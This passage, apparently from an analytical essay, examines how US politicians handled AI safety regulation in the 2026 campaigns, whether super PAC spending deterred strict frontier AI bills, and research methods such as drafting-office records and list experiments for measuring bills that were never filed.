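Individual campaigns followed the same pattern. McMorrow was one of the Democrats praised for putting AI "front and center", yet the plan she described in Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) would ban mobile phones in classrooms and stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Gizmodo cites a Washington Post count in which candidates in 40% of races listed AI and data centres as an issue on their websites, more than mentioned crypto, Israel or manufacturing. Because the Post counted AI and data centres together, the figure includes candidates concerned only with data centre construction.

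In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they agreed with Sanders that AI companies should stop building machines that humans cannot control. About half did not reply, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Only Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, answered directly. He said a pause was fine, "but then what?", and turned to energy policy. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff discussed data centres but declined to comment on halting the technology. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called Democrats "overly cautious" and guessed that some were waiting for the November results.

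A politician can support audits without endorsing a halt to AI development, so these silences are weak evidence of where candidates stand on ordinary safety rules. Hardly anyone criticised Sanders either, which suggests uncertainty about voters' views more than fear of donors.

Talk of the dangers of AI itself increased in September, a change that Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) connects with growing anxiety about the risks of the rapidly developing technology. Jeffries assured viewers in a Sunday television interview that his party was acting on those risks. Mills and Curi note that by the end of October, members of Congress had proposed rules on model transparency and "kill switches" for shutting systems down. In a few weeks, news about AI did more to bring safety into politics than Public First's ads, which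 rarely mentioned safety.

A moderately effective threat would produce the gap between data centres and safety, because until September few votes depended on frontier AI rules and most politicians had little reason to risk an attack over them. But politicians with no interest in those rules would have behaved the same way, and there were probably more of them than politicians who considered a strict bill and decided against it.

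### Party positions since November

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports. Democratic strategists drew a similar lesson at a party conference in Denver the following week. Data analyst David Shor told the audience they were "watching the birth of a new political issue" on which voters of both parties want regulation.

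Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, said voters had not known which party to trust on AI at the start of the election cycle and now favoured Democrats. His group announced $1.1 million of research into how to talk to voters about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Maddie Kriger, the group's chief program officer, gave a reason beyond electricity prices, saying that "more and worse AI incidents" were possible within a year.

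The strategists were now advising Democrats to say more about AI, after consultants had advised them in the spring to say less. The strategists run a group that raises money for this purpose, so they were unlikely to advise anything else. The money is for research on messages, and the party is still far from agreeing on a bill. In November, Representative Lori Trahan called for a federal law that leaves stronger state laws in place, but the Democratic leaders who will control both chambers in January have not committed to it. Among Republicans, DeSantis has kept his distance from Trump on AI, and Trump still opposes regulating it.

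### Bills that nobody filed

None of this evidence includes the people a threat deters most completely, such as a legislator who asks for a draft bill but never files it, or an engineer who decides not to run for Congress after watching what happened to Bores.

A rising number of bills can hide many that legislators were afraid to file. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that state legislators filed 100 strict AI bills in one year, and that growing public concern would have led them to file 200 the next. If fear of super PAC attacks stops 60 of those, observers see a 40% increase to 140 bills and conclude that nobody is afraid, even though fear stopped 30% of the bills legislators would have filed.

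Researchers could find some of the bills that were never introduced by checking with legislative drafting offices, which write bills at members' request. Where a state will release them, the offices' records would show how many requests about frontier AI ended without a bill. Comparing requests before and after 17 November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores, would be most useful if researchers also compared the network's first four states with similar ones. Lists of co-sponsors would show who withdrew and when. Archived campaign websites would show which candidates deleted a promise on AI safety, which is more informative than how many sites mention AI on one day.

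Groups that recruit candidates could record why people decline to run. Interviews would help less, because few politicians will admit to giving up a belief out of fear. A list experiment would partly hide each politician's answer. Researchers show half of a large sample of legislators four reasons for not sponsoring a bill and ask how many apply, but not which. The other half see the same four reasons plus a fifth, fear of super PAC spending. If the first group reports an average of 1.9 reasons and the second 2.2, the difference implies that about 30% counted that fear among their reasons.

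The easiest way to test whether super PACs deter legislators is to compare legislators at different points in the electoral calendar. Those who are retiring, or whose primaries have just passed, have less to fear from the super PACs than colleagues who face a primary in a few weeks. If the threat matters, the less exposed legislators should sponsor more bills on frontier AI than members of the same party with similar views who still face a primary.
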